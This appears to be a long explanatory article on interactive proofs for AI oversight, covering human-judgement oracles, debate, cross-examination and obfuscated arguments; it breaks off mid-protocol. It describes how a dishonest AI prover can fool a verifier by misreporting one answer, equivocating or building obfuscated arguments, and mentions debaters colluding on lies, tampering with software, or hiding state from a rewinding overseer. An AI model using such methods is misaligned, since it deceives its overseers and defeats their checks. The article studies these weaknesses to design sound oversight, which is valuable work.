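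The gap between 98.8% and 60.3% is an example of a system that can give a correct answer but cannot prove it. Intermediate steps nearly closed the gap here, but only because a fast algorithm for producing the proofs already existed. A theorem also guarantees that transcript learning succeeds, with a number of examples that grows as the square of the length of the prover's messages, but it assumes a simple optimisation landscape that neural networks don't have.

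Since 2024, developers have widely adopted reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Amit and colleagues describe as an implementation of their second method. Many of the checkers used in this training only compare the output with a stored answer, so they work for training but can't verify the answer to a user's new question. Models that write proofs in a formal language such as Lean fit the definition, because a program can check each proof. For most other tasks, someone would first have to design a sound verifier, and the current method also requires a separate model for each task.

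### Learning the verifier as well

Prover-verifier games are meant to avoid the need to design a verifier by hand. Cem Anil and colleagues introduced them in 2021 as games between two neural networks, in which the prover sends one message and the verifier then makes a decision. Training rewards the verifier for correct decisions, while the prover has a different goal. The hope is that training leads to an equilibrium, where neither network gains by changing its strategy, and that the resulting strategies form a valid proof system.

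Hammond and Adam-Day constructed a problem for which a valid proof system exists, but where being an equilibrium of the one-message game is neither necessary nor sufficient for being valid. Even when the game works as intended, a single message limits it to problems in NP. Their own protocol allows many rounds. With ideal players, it can handle problems in PSPACE, and a version with two provers can handle those in NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates of up to exponential length.

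The early experiments used only small models and simple problems. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in a game of Anil's type, with a "helpful" prover that argues for correct solutions and a "sneaky" one that tries to get wrong solutions accepted. According to Hammond and Adam-Day, the helpful prover became more accurate during training and the verifier became harder to fool. Kirchner's team mainly wanted solutions that people could follow. The verifier's robustness against attacks seen in training does not guarantee that it would resist a new prover.

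*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, from September 2026, sorts earlier work by this difference, namely whether each guarantee limits false acceptance for every prover strategy or only the average error over a distribution of tasks. Self-proving models offer the first kind of guarantee because people write the verifiers and prove them sound. For games with learned verifiers, AISI still lists as open questions which problems allow any provable guarantees and how closely those problems resemble the ones that arise when AI systems are in use.

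## When correctness rests on human judgement

OpenAI's alignment team recruited Aaronson in 2022 partly to find out whether theorems such as IP = PSPACE could help a weak verifier learn the truth from a powerful AI. He saw an obvious difficulty, which was that nobody can state "this AI will do what I want" mathematically.

Theorists partly address this by treating a lawyer's judgement of a single clause as an oracle, which needs no definition, and formalising only the procedure that chooses the questions and combines the answers. One such procedure asks about each of a contract's 10,000 passages and reports "yes" if at least 95% are sound. The claim that it reports "yes" is precise even though the lawyer's standards are not. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026), the oracle can also be a physician who judges whether an employee is fit to work at heights,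 or a laboratory test of a new drug.

The reply has two limitations. First, an oracle is a fixed function, so its answer to a question never depends on what came before, whereas a lawyer may get tired or change her mind. Second, someone still has to supply the procedure. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem the case where the overseer has no description of the computation. Aaronson's example is such a case, because nobody knows which short questions would settle whether an AI will do what its user wants.

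### Why the polynomial method fails

A result *relativises* if it stays true when every party has access to the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. IP = PSPACE does not relativise. In the formula "(*a* or *b*) and *J*(*a*, *b*)", for example, *J* is a judge's yes-or-no answer. At the end of the sum-check protocol, the verifier has to evaluate the formula at a point such as *a* = 2, *b* = 3. The bracket gives 2 + 3 − 6 = −1, but *J*(2, 3) has no value, because the judge has no such question to answer.

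The verifier could try to get the missing value from a polynomial that matches the judge's answers at the four real inputs. If the judge answers "yes" exactly when *b* is true, the simplest such polynomial is *b*, which equals 3 at this point. If the judge instead answers "no" when *a* and *b* are both true, the polynomial becomes (1 − *a*)*b*, which equals −3. Each of the four answers affects the result, so the verifier needs all of them, and with 300 letters it would need 2³⁰⁰. The prover could supply the value, but the verifier could not check it.

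A cleverer proof would not help. Richard Chang and colleagues showed in 1994 that IP = PSPACE is false relative to some oracles, as Guan and colleagues recount. Lund and colleagues could succeed despite the oracle that Fortnow and Sipser had constructed because their method works only for formulas that the verifier can inspect.

AISI's alignment team concludes that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety, since an overseer can question people but cannot write them out as circuits. Guan and colleagues add that nobody knows what abilities future AI systems will have, which is a reason to favour results that hold for any black box. The requirement matters only when the check involves such a black box, so the verifier for greatest common divisors, which needs no human judgement, can use any technique. Irving and colleagues recovered a relativising result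 for PSPACE by adding a second prover who argues the opposite side, but this requires one of the two provers to be honest.

### One wrong answer in ten thousand

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* that no single-prover protocol works for every computation in the random oracle model (ROM), where the oracle's answers are random. For every length *t*, there is a computation of about *t* steps that no verifier can check with far fewer than *t* queries to the oracle. This holds even for protocols that are interactive or only computationally sound.

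Suppose a procedure sends 10,000 yes-or-no questions to the oracle and outputs whether the number of "yes" answers is even. A cheating prover picks one question at random, pretends the oracle gave the opposite answer, and otherwise behaves honestly. Its messages are identical to those an honest prover would send if that answer had been different, in which case the verifier would have to accept. The verifier can therefore detect the lie only by asking the oracle that question. If it asks 100 of the 10,000, it finds the lie 1% of the time. The cheating prover also needs no more computation than an honest one, so no hardness assumption can rule it out.

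Barbara and colleagues prove a second limit. To prove that there is a document that passes a set of checks, the prover must send messages roughly as long as the document, even if the verifier may ask many more questions than there are checks.

Read strictly, the contract example has the same weakness as the even-or-odd procedure. If one unsound passage makes the whole contract unsound, a prover can get a bad contract accepted by misreporting only one answer.

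### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

Chen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be *ε-robust*, meaning that, for every input, changing up to a fraction *ε* of the oracle's answers leaves the output the same. A prover who claims a false output must then misreport more than that fraction of the answers, which is enough for random checks to detect.

Suppose a prover can support a false result only by misreporting at least 1% of 10,000 judgements, or 100 of them. One random check then misses the misreported judgements with probability at most 0.99, and *q* independent checks all miss them with probability at most 0.99^*q*, which is about 0.001 for *q* = 690. The verifier would need the same 690 checks for ten million judgements, because the number of checks depends only on the fraction that must be misreported. If that fraction were 10%, 66 checks would be enough, and if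 it were 0.1%, the verifier would need about 6,900. If the prover misreports only one of the 10,000 judgements, 690 checks catch it only 7% of the time.

The definition is more demanding when later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose a lawyer first decides which country's law governs a contract and then answers 9,999 questions under that law. If a prover misreports the first answer, all the later questions change, and the prover can answer them all truthfully. Chen and colleagues count this as one changed answer in 10,000, so the procedure is not 1%-robust if the result depends on the governing law.

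### Fixing the answers in advance

The verifier has no time to read the prover's whole list of answers. Random checks are useful only if the list leads to the claimed result and the prover cannot change it after learning which entries the verifier will check.

Chen and colleagues begin with *proofs of proximity*, in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long string. It accepts if the string has a certain property, and probably rejects if more than a fraction *ε* of the entries would have to change for the string to have it. Here the string is the true record of questions and answers, and the property is that the record leads to "yes". If "yes" is false, robustness means that the true record is far from every record that leads to "yes", so the verifier probably rejects.

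The verifier does not have the true record, so it asks the prover for the entries it will check. It puts each question to the oracle and compares the answers. It also uses the layer-by-layer protocol for circuits to confirm that these were the right questions.

That protocol cannot handle questions that depend on earlier answers, because the computation that produces those questions consults the oracle. For such questions, the prover and verifier work backwards through the levels of questions, with a new proof of proximity for each level. A cheating prover could exploit this, because a proof of proximity establishes only that *some* record close to the true one fits, and the prover might rely on a different record at each level.

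To close it, the prover starts by sending a checksum for each level, a short string that no two records near the true one share. For example, if the verifier has to allow for one changed entry, the checksum can be the sum of the entries together with the sum of each entry times its position. For the record 1, 0, 1, 1 these are 3 and 8. Two records that each differ from this one in at most one place differ from each other in at most two, and no change in one or two places preserves both sums, so the two records have different checksums. To allow for 100 changes, the prover sends 200 such sums. The checksum requires no hardness assumption, but its length grows with the number of changes it must allow for.

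A hash function makes this shorter. In the computational version, the prover commits to the whole record with a hash-tree root like Kilian's and gives a succinct argument that the committed record leads to the claimed result. It then opens 2/*ε* random entries, which the verifier checks with the oracle. For *ε* = 1%, the verifier checks 200 entries, and a false record passes with probability 0.13. Repetition lowers the error, provided the prover cannot find hash collisions.

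Guan and colleagues rely on an overseer's ability to save and restore an AI model's state, which it cannot do with a person. Once the model has settled on its record, the overseer saves the model's state, asks for one entry, restores the state and asks for the next. No answer can depend on the other requests, so the model has no advantage over a prover who wrote everything down beforehand. The soundness is statistical and needs no cryptography, but it fails if the model can store information somewhere the overseer does not reset.

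### Oracles that are polynomials

Chen and colleagues also give a protocol for computations that are not robust. It requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial that the parties can evaluate at any point of a finite field.

Suppose the oracle squares numbers modulo 101 and the computation queries it on 3 and 5. The prover finds a polynomial that lists the queries, *G*(*z*) = 1 + 2*z*, since *G*(1) = 3 and *G*(2) = 5. It also computes *F*(*z*) = (1 + 2*z*)², which lists the answers 9 and 25. It commits to both polynomials and proves that these queries and answers lead to the claimed result. The verifier then draws a random point, say 10, and obtains *G*(10) = 21 and *F*(10) = 37. It asks the oracle for the square of 21, gets 37 and accepts.

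A prover who wants the second answer to be 26 needs a different polynomial, such as *F*(*z*) + *z* − 1. At 10 this gives 46, and the verifier rejects. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two of the 101 points, so one false answer changes the polynomial almost everywhere. A single query to the oracle therefore usually reveals it, and in a large field the chance of missing it is negligible. The impossibility proof does not apply, because nobody can change one answer of such an oracle without changing others.

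The table leaves out constant factors, logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the strength of the cryptography. The input has length *n*, and the full computation has depth *D* and makes *ℓ* oracle queries in *d* successive levels. The first two protocols have error 2^(−*σ*), and the others have a fixed error.

| Protocol | Verifier's time | Questions to the oracle | Rounds | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
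| Robust, one level of questions | *σ*(*εℓD* + 1/*ε* + *n*) | *σ*/*ε* | *D* | statistical |
| Robust, several levels | *σd*(*εℓD* + 1/*ε* + *n*) | *σd*/*ε* | *dD* | statistical |
| Robust, with a hash function | 1/*ε* + *n* | 1/*ε* | constant | computational |
| Robust, with rewinding (Guan and colleagues) | 1/*ε* + *n* + length of output, after reading the circuit once | 1/*ε* | logarithmic | statistical, if the verifier can reset the prover |
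| Low-degree oracle | *n* | 1 | logarithmic | computational |

Because of the term *εℓD*, the verifier's time in the first two protocols still grows with the size of the computation, though the number of oracle queries does not.

### Signed answers

If the oracle signs its answers, the computation does not need to be robust. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The prover collects a signed answer to each question and proves that every answer in its record carries a valid signature, so it would have to forge a signature to include even one false answer. Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, build such proofs for long-running computations, such as a conversation. The prover updates a short proof after each step, and anyone can check it without consulting the oracle.

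For unsigned answers, they construct similar proofs of robust computations, but the verifier must keep a key secret because it determines which answers the verifier will check. They also prove that robustness alone is not enough to combine short public setup data with a check that uses few oracle questions and no randomness. A prover could work out which answers such a check would examine and lie about others.

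Signatures also let a verifier check claims about data that stays secret. Chiesa and colleagues prove that this cannot be done in general without signatures, even if the verifier can run for as long as the computation itself. For example, a drug company may claim that a secret molecule passes every laboratory test. A partner cannot tell whether it does without asking the laboratory, and to ask, the partner has to know the molecule's structure. If the laboratory signs its results, the company can prove that it holds valid signatures without revealing the molecule.

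This works well for a database or a laboratory. But a physician would have to answer every question the computation needs and sign each answer, so only the verifier saves time. Everyone must also trust the signer to sign only genuine answers.

### Whether human judgement fits the assumptions

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption because people make mistakes, and a result that a few mistaken answers could overturn does not mean much. The assumption is reasonable for an overall rating of an essay, but in other tasks a single item rightly decides the outcome. For example, one memo among hundreds of pages can show that a company broke the law. A prover can establish that such a memo exists by producing it, and a lawyer has to answer only one question to check it. The claim that *no* such memo exists is fragile, because a prover can defend it falsely by misreporting a single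 document.

One suggested remedy is redundancy, such as rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This makes each answer more reliable but does not necessarily make the computation more robust. If five lawyers read each of 10,000 passages and one passage is unsound, a cheating prover has to misreport three of 50,000 answers, a smaller fraction than the one in 10,000 it would have to misreport with a single reader per passage. Redundancy works better when the overseer knows in advance which question is pivotal. If about 200 lawyers give an opinion on which law governs the contract, a prover has to misreport about 100 of some 10,200 answers, or roughly 1%. These opinions must also be independent enough that the lawyers do not share the same mistake.

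No general method can make every computation robust to 1% of answers being wrong without making it impractically large. If one existed, a verifier could apply it and then check any computation with a few hundred questions, which Barbara and colleagues proved impossible. Chen and colleagues do not establish which realistic tasks redundancy can help.

The only measurements so far come from an experiment by Guan and colleagues. Their oracle was a small image classifier that is given six pixels of a handwritten digit and identifies the digit correctly 59% of the time. The computation ran it on up to 67 million random six-pixel views of one image and took the majority vote. Typically 30% to 32% of the answers could change without affecting the result, and the verifier needed only about 76 questions to bring the error below one in a trillion. But they had selected 50 images for which the vote was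 already fairly robust. They point out that a verifier could estimate a majority just as well by sampling about 76 views itself, without a prover. The protocol becomes useful when a computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose new questions, and the experiment did neither.

Another assumption is that the honest prover knows the oracle's answers to all the questions. A model can look up every entry of a database, but it cannot consult a lawyer 10,000 times without defeating the purpose, so it has to predict her answers. In the hash-based protocol, the verifier rejects after a single mismatch. An honest model that predicts the lawyer's answers correctly 99.9% of the time would therefore pass 690 checks only about half the time. The verifier could tolerate a few mismatches, but it would then need more checks to tell an imperfect honest model from a dishonest one.

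Human judgement also has no known algebraic structure. A database can be turned into a low-degree polynomial, although evaluating it at a new point requires combining all the entries. Doing the same with a lawyer's judgement would require her answer to every question anyone could ask. Chen and colleagues see their protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. An overseer could replace the lawyer with such a model, trained to imitate her. The classical protocols would apply again because the model is an ordinary circuit, but they would prove only what the model's verdict is, and the lawyer might disagree with it.

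## Debate between two provers

When a prover misreports one of a lawyer's 10,000 answers, a verifier working alone has little chance of finding the lie, but a second prover who knows the true answers can point to it. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed a protocol in which two AI systems, Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true, useful information, and the game is zero-sum. The debates take place during training. Afterwards, the overseer can use a system's opening answer without a debate, because a system that has learned to play well opens with an answer it could defend.

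Suppose a judge asks where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind. Each reply attacks a single point, so the debate follows one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. Alice can't switch her answer to Hawaii, since Bali was enough to defeat Alaska.

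### Finding one wrong line

The debaters can find a wrong line in a long calculation by repeatedly halving it, even though the calculation has no obvious weakest point. Suppose Alice adds up eight invoices, for 4, 7, 1, 9, 3, 6, 2 and 8 pounds, and claims a total of 41, when the true total is 40.

1. Alice states the running total after four invoices as 21. This is right, so Bob says that the error is in the second half.
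2. Alice states the total after six invoices as 31. The true figure is 30, so Bob points to the fifth and sixth invoices.
3. Alice states the total after five invoices as 24. This is right, so Bob points to the sixth.
4. The judge reads the sixth invoice, finds that 24 + 6 is 30 and not 31, and rules against Alice.

Alice could have hidden the error elsewhere, but if the total is wrong, at least one of the two halves must be wrong too. Eight lines take three halvings and a million take twenty, but the judge checks only one line in either case. The same method works when each line is a question for a lawyer. To settle whether an even number of 10,000 passages are sound, the debaters need 14 halvings and the lawyer reads one passage.

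Debate can check even exponentially long calculations. To check a claim about the number of primes below 2ⁿ, the debaters halve the range *n* times, and the judge tests whether one number is prime. The fastest direct method Irving and colleagues knew of for counting the primes takes about 2^(*n*/2) steps.

### Why optimal play reaches PSPACE

An algorithm with a polynomial amount of memory may run for exponentially many steps, but a polynomial number of halvings reduces the run to one step, and the judge can read each intermediate state. Irving and colleagues proved the theorem differently, using statements that alternate "there is" with "for every". For "for every *a* there is a *b* such that (*a* or *b*)", Bob chooses *a*, Alice chooses *b*, and the judge evaluates (*a* or *b*). If the statement is true, Alice has a winning reply to every choice Bob can make, and if it is false, Bob has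 a choice that she cannot answer.

With a single statement by Alice, debate can solve the problems in NP. A reply by Bob extends this to claims of the form "there is an *x* such that for every *y* ...", and each further turn adds another alternation. With a polynomial number of turns, optimal play solves every problem in PSPACE. Debate can't solve problems outside PSPACE, for the same reason that a single prover can't.

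The theorem still holds when the computation can consult an oracle, such as a judge. In the formula "(*a* or *b*) and *J*(*a*, *b*)", where *J* is a judge's opinion, the debaters choose true or false for *a* and *b*, and the judge then gives one opinion on an actual case, so nobody has to evaluate *J*(2, 3). *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes earlier work on competing provers by Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian in 1997. Their protocols needed fewer rounds but used algebraic techniques that do not relativise, meaning that they do not generally carry over to computations with an oracle.

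### Cross-examination

In late 2019 a team at OpenAI had people debate physics puzzles. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes a dishonest argument that when air escapes from a bubble inside an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, but it doesn't follow that the water spills over. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning helped answer the objection.

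The team addressed this by letting Bob question a copy of Alice as she was when she made the claim. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument Bob will attack. If it always gives the same meaning, Bob attacks the part of the argument that is false under that meaning. If its answers vary, he shows the judge the contradiction. If Alice is a language model, the overseer only has to delete the messages after the claim to create the copy.

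Cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, where a certificate can be exponentially long. Nobody could send or read such a certificate, but Bob can ask separate copies of Alice about individual parts of it. Their answers will agree reliably only if Alice settled on one certificate from the start.

This creates a new difficulty for training, because Alice has an incentive to be unpredictable to Bob, who may be a copy of her, but her own copies have to give matching answers. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams, where teammates must make the same move but cannot secretly agree on it. They suspect that the game has no equilibrium.

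### What a complexity class says about practice

Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, compared debate with other training proposals by the complexity classes they access. In his definition, a proposal accesses a class if, for every problem in it, a polynomial-time human can give feedback such that any optimal model answers correctly. A follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, showed that several proposals access larger classes than he had first shown. The results are lower bounds, so a proposal might access still larger classes.

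| Class | Problems it contains | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| P | solvable in polynomial time | imitating a person |
| PSPACE | solvable with polynomial memory | debate |
| EXP | solvable in exponential time | amplification, recursive reward modelling, market making |
| NEXP | "yes" answers have certificates of up to exponential length | debate with cross-examination |
| R | solvable by any algorithm that always halts | amplification and market making with pointers |

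In amplification, a person splits a question into smaller ones, has the model answer them, and combines the answers. The model learns to give the combined answer directly. In recursive reward modelling, models help people evaluate other models. In market making, one model predicts what the judge will finally believe, while another looks for arguments that change the prediction. Pointers let a person refer to texts that are too long to read.

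All of these results assume optimal models. Unless White played perfectly, a win for Black in a game of Go doesn't show that Black could have forced it. Hubinger notes that without optimal play, debate can only settle problems whose answers a polynomial-time human can verify directly, which is the class NP. A commenter on his post objected that no physical machine can solve problems outside P, so proofs about optimal models don't establish that real ones are safe. Another replied that the classes are better read as analogies, since a person can solve a 3-SAT formula with fewer than ten brackets but can't multiply a trillion numbers, even though 3-SAT is NP-complete and the multiplication is in P.

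The catalogue is useful for comparing how much each design could help a judge in principle. A higher complexity class doesn't make a proposal safer, and it may require play that no trained system can approach.

### Debaters with limited computing power

In the 2018 theorem, the honest debater may need exponential time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras make debate doubly efficient and require the honest debater to win even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power.

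Their simplest protocol uses cross-examination. Alice writes out a whole computation, Bob names one line he says is wrong, and the judge reads that line and the earlier lines it depends on. For a computation of *T* steps, each honest debater needs time proportional to *T* log *T*. The judge needs at most one answer from the human oracle, however large *T* is. Unlimited computing power doesn't help a dishonest Alice, because a computation with a false result must contain a wrong line, and Bob can find it by running the computation himself.

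People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow human answers to be random. In their example, a model reviews studies of caffeine and learning and must exclude any study with a clear methodological flaw.

1. Alice states the probability that a person would see such a flaw in a given study, say 3/4.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop the whole part, so 0.62 and 0.71 give 0.33. Since 0.33 is below 3/4, they treat the study as flawed.
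3. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks that 3/4 is wrong. Human raters then judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

The combined number is random as long as one debater draws honestly. This solves a problem that Irving and colleagues had left open. In a simulation with random events, a dishonest Alice could choose outcomes that were each plausible but together led to a very unlikely result, and halving would reveal no wrong step.

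The protocol for random answers also assumes that the computation is *K-Lipschitz*, meaning that changing every answer's probability by at most *δ* changes the probability of a final "yes" by less than *K* times *δ*. The number of human judgements grows as *K*², so it stays constant only if *K* does. *K* is large when the computation checks whether the number of "yes" answers among 10,000 is even or odd. If each answer had a 0.01% chance of coming out the other way, the result would flip about 43% of the time, so *K* is above 4,000. Debate can handle this computation when the lawyer's answers are fixed, but when they are random, the computation must again tolerate small errors.

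Under the theorem, the number of judgements of the disputed step does not grow with the length of the computation, but it can still be large. With the constants in the published protocol, even *K* = 1 requires about 20 million judgements, though a tighter analysis might reduce this.

The drawback of these protocols is that Alice must write out the full argument in steps that people could check if they had enough time. She may propose her own plan, but she must justify it in the same way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a very capable system might do polynomial-time computations that have no such written form.

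Like an honest single prover, Alice must predict human judgements. If she mispredicts ten of a lawyer's 10,000 fixed answers, a dishonest Bob can win by pointing to any one of those ten, even if her conclusion is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether approximate knowledge of human judgement would be enough.

### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's effort in bits. The *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no function is the minimum number of bits a judge must read, counting both the input and the transcript, to reach the right verdict whenever the honest debater plays optimally. Both debaters have unlimited computing power.

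If a function depends on all *n* bits of its input, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits. A judge who chooses each position based on the bits already read can reach fewer than 2^*q* different positions with *q* readings, across all possible inputs, and every input bit must be reachable. For a million-bit input, the minimum is about 20 readings.

If a circuit of *s* gates computes the function, the judge can decide by reading log₂ *s* + 3 bits. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names a faulty one. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂ *s* bits, then the claimed values of the gate and its two inputs, which take one bit each. For a billion gates, the total is 33 bits. For very shallow circuits, the judge can read fewer bits under a different protocol, in which the debaters trace a path from the output to one input. The judge then reads at most *d* + 1 bits,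 where *d* is the circuit's depth.

The same trick shortens any debate, because Alice can write out the judge's procedure and Bob can point to an error in what she writes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the functions with query complexity proportional to log *n* are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with extra advice for each input length. Letting the judge make random choices reduces the lower bound by at most about three bits.

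The paper concludes that the judge needs at least around 20 readings for a million-bit input, however complex the problem is. If the judge's procedure has a trillion gates, the paper's construction takes 43 readings. That is still very few, though the debaters may have to produce an enormous transcript. The paper leaves open what happens when the debaters have limited computing power or the judge must consult human values.

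The upper bound also links debate to a central problem of complexity theory, which is to prove that some explicit function needs large circuits. If a function in NP had query complexity of at least log₂ *n* + 6, every circuit for it would need at least 8*n* gates. When the paper appeared in February 2026, the best known lower bound for an explicit function was about 5*n* gates, so proving that a function in NP had this query complexity would have been a breakthrough.

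In November an OpenAI model beat that record. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model proved that deciding whether all items in a list are different takes more than *n* times a power of log *n* gates, which eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of *n*. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) adds a Lean proof of the step from the networks in OpenAI's paper to ordinary circuits. A bound of 8*n* would therefore no longer be a record. The new theorem doesn't show that a judge must read more bits, because a lower bound on bits read implies a lower bound on gates, not the reverse.

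### What debate takes for granted

Irving and colleagues assume that the debaters are about equally strong, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. Training one model to play both sides gives them equal ability, but their tasks may still differ. Whoever speaks first may have an advantage, and Barnes and colleagues found that a dishonest debater who set the framework for a question could put the honest one on the defensive. Simultaneous statements and a second debate with the roles swapped can reduce these advantages. The doubly efficient protocols don't require equal strength, as long as Alice writes the argument out and the honest debater can check it.

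Debate also requires that each debater gain by exposing the other's errors, though both may give the same answer and neither has to defend a falsehood. Irving and colleagues rejected rewarding both for honesty, because the two could then agree on a consistent set of lies. They also worry that a sufficiently capable Alice might tamper with the software so that both sides win, but they reply that Bob could win by reporting it. This assumes that Bob still cares about winning the debate as the overseer set it up, which rewarding him during training does not guarantee. The assumption matters even more after training if the overseer accepts Alice's answer whenever Bob raises no objection, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras suggest.

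The central claim of "AI Safety via Debate" (2018) is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Informal games supported this. In them, two people argued over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel to the judge. Barnes and colleagues had less success with debates about physics. They report that dishonest debaters often dodged questions, and that free-form debates didn't work reliably even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. They responded by adding stricter rules and cross-examination, and thought both looked promising.

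The claim is also doubtful when a conclusion rests on many weak pieces of evidence, since a debate examines only one of them. Alice can state her confidence in each piece, so that Bob wins only by showing that she overstated one. Irving and colleagues expect this to work when the pieces combine in a simple way, such as by addition, but are unsure about other cases. A judge's prejudices can also hinder Bob, who may need a true premise that the judge refuses to believe.

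Even an unbiased judge can't help if Bob knows that Alice's argument is false but can't find the faulty step. Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem with a puzzle about water squirting from two pipes. The debater was sure that one argument was wrong, because its conclusion would have allowed a perpetual motion machine, but couldn't find the mistake.

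## Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The debater with the water pipes knew that an argument was wrong but couldn't say where. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described this as a general weakness of debate. An *obfuscated argument* supports a false conclusion with many steps, only a few of them wrong, and neither debater can feasibly find the wrong ones. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong, which a dishonest debater can also say about a long argument that is entirely correct. In both cases, one side trusts the argument, the other doesn't, and nearly every step the judge checks is right.

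The theorem that debate can decide any problem in PSPACE assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. A debater can then always find the wrong step in an opponent's argument, so the difficulty of flaws nobody can find does not arise.

### A number with no visible factor

One can prove that a number is composite without finding a factor. If *N* is an odd prime, then 2^(*N*−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by *N*. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves remainder 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation does not reveal its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test refines this idea and works quickly even for numbers with hundreds of digits. Finding the factors of such numbers is much harder, and widely used encryption relies on that difficulty.

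Suppose *N* is the product of two secret 300-digit primes, and Alice, who doesn't need to know the factors, claims that *N* is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of *N* into 100 intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of these claims is false, because the smaller prime lies in that range. Bob knows this because he has run a primality test, but he can't name the interval. If he guesses, he is right about one time in 100, and when he is wrong, Alice has a true claim to defend. If he guesses right, she splits that interval into 100 smaller ones and he has to guess again. It takes about 150 rounds to get down to a single number, and the chance that he guesses right every time is about one in 10³⁰⁰.

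Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate. Bob could explain to the judge that factoring is far harder than following a proof that the test works, so his failure to find an error among the intervals shouldn't count for much. They worry more about flawed arguments that look like honest ones, and they describe how to construct them.

To defend a false statement *F*, Alice picks a statement *A* that both debaters think is about 50% likely. She then claims both *A* and "if *A*, then *F*". The first claim is false if *A* is false, and the second is false if *A* is true, because a true statement can't imply a false one. Alice can split each claim again using a new uncertain statement *B*. For example, she can replace *A* with "if *B*, then *A*" and "if (if *B*, then *A*), then *A*". Both of these are true when *A* is true, and exactly one is false when *A* is false. Each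 round doubles the number of claims and leaves exactly one false, so after ten rounds neither debater can tell which of the 1,024 claims is false.

### What happened in the physics debates

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question they studied, including puzzles about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They saw no way to find the flaw except by looking at every claim. The honest arguments were also long. Two that they wrote out less than halfway already had around 30 claims each. The two sides barely disagreed about any single claim at the end of a branch. The largest gap was between about 100% and 96%, and a judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side.

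This evidence is informal and comes from a small group of people who knew what they were looking for. When asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes said that nobody had tested this systematically. In 2025 she added that the honest debaters might have done better with more independent lines of evidence.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can do less than they had hoped. If the honest debater runs in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, where a prover sends one message and the verifier runs a randomised check on it. They think this matters in practice because experts are often right to be 90% confident in an answer that they couldn't justify to a layperson step by step. An expert may rely on intuition from solving many problems, and a trained model may do the same.

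The doubly efficient protocols avoid obfuscation by making Alice write out the whole argument, which may be far too long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explores another remedy, in which Bob tests whether Alice can answer the kind of question her argument depends on. In the factoring example, he multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether a given interval contains a factor of the product. He knows the answer, so he can catch her if she bluffs. For this to work, Bob needs questions whose answers he already knows and that Alice can't tell from real ones, and he can't always make them. For instance, the question might be whether there is a string that, combined with a given one, has a hash that meets a fixed target. To make a question he knows has the answer yes, Bob would have to find such a string, which is the hard problem itself. Alice could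 also admit that she doesn't know, and it isn't clear what a judge should conclude from that.

### Betting on the direction of an error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then has to show where his estimates are wrong. If neither can locate a flaw, Bob wins.

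The argument has *d* levels, and a number *ρ* greater than 1 sets how fast the stakes grow. At the start, Alice says whether the main claim is true and Bob gives a probability that it is. A trusted random draw with this probability produces a "yes" or "no", and Alice earns 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) if it matches her answer. Each round then has five steps:

1. Alice bets that Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
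2. She breaks the claim into *q* subclaims, which a fixed rule combines into a verdict on the claim.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on how the earlier ones turn out.
4. Trusted random draws turn these probabilities into answers, and the rule combines them into 1 for "true" or 0 for "false". If Alice bet "too low", she receives this result minus Bob's earlier probability, multiplied by the stake. If she bet "too high", the sign is reversed, and "about right" pays nothing. Bob loses whatever she gains.
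5. Alice picks the subclaim for the next round, where the stake is *ρ* times as large.

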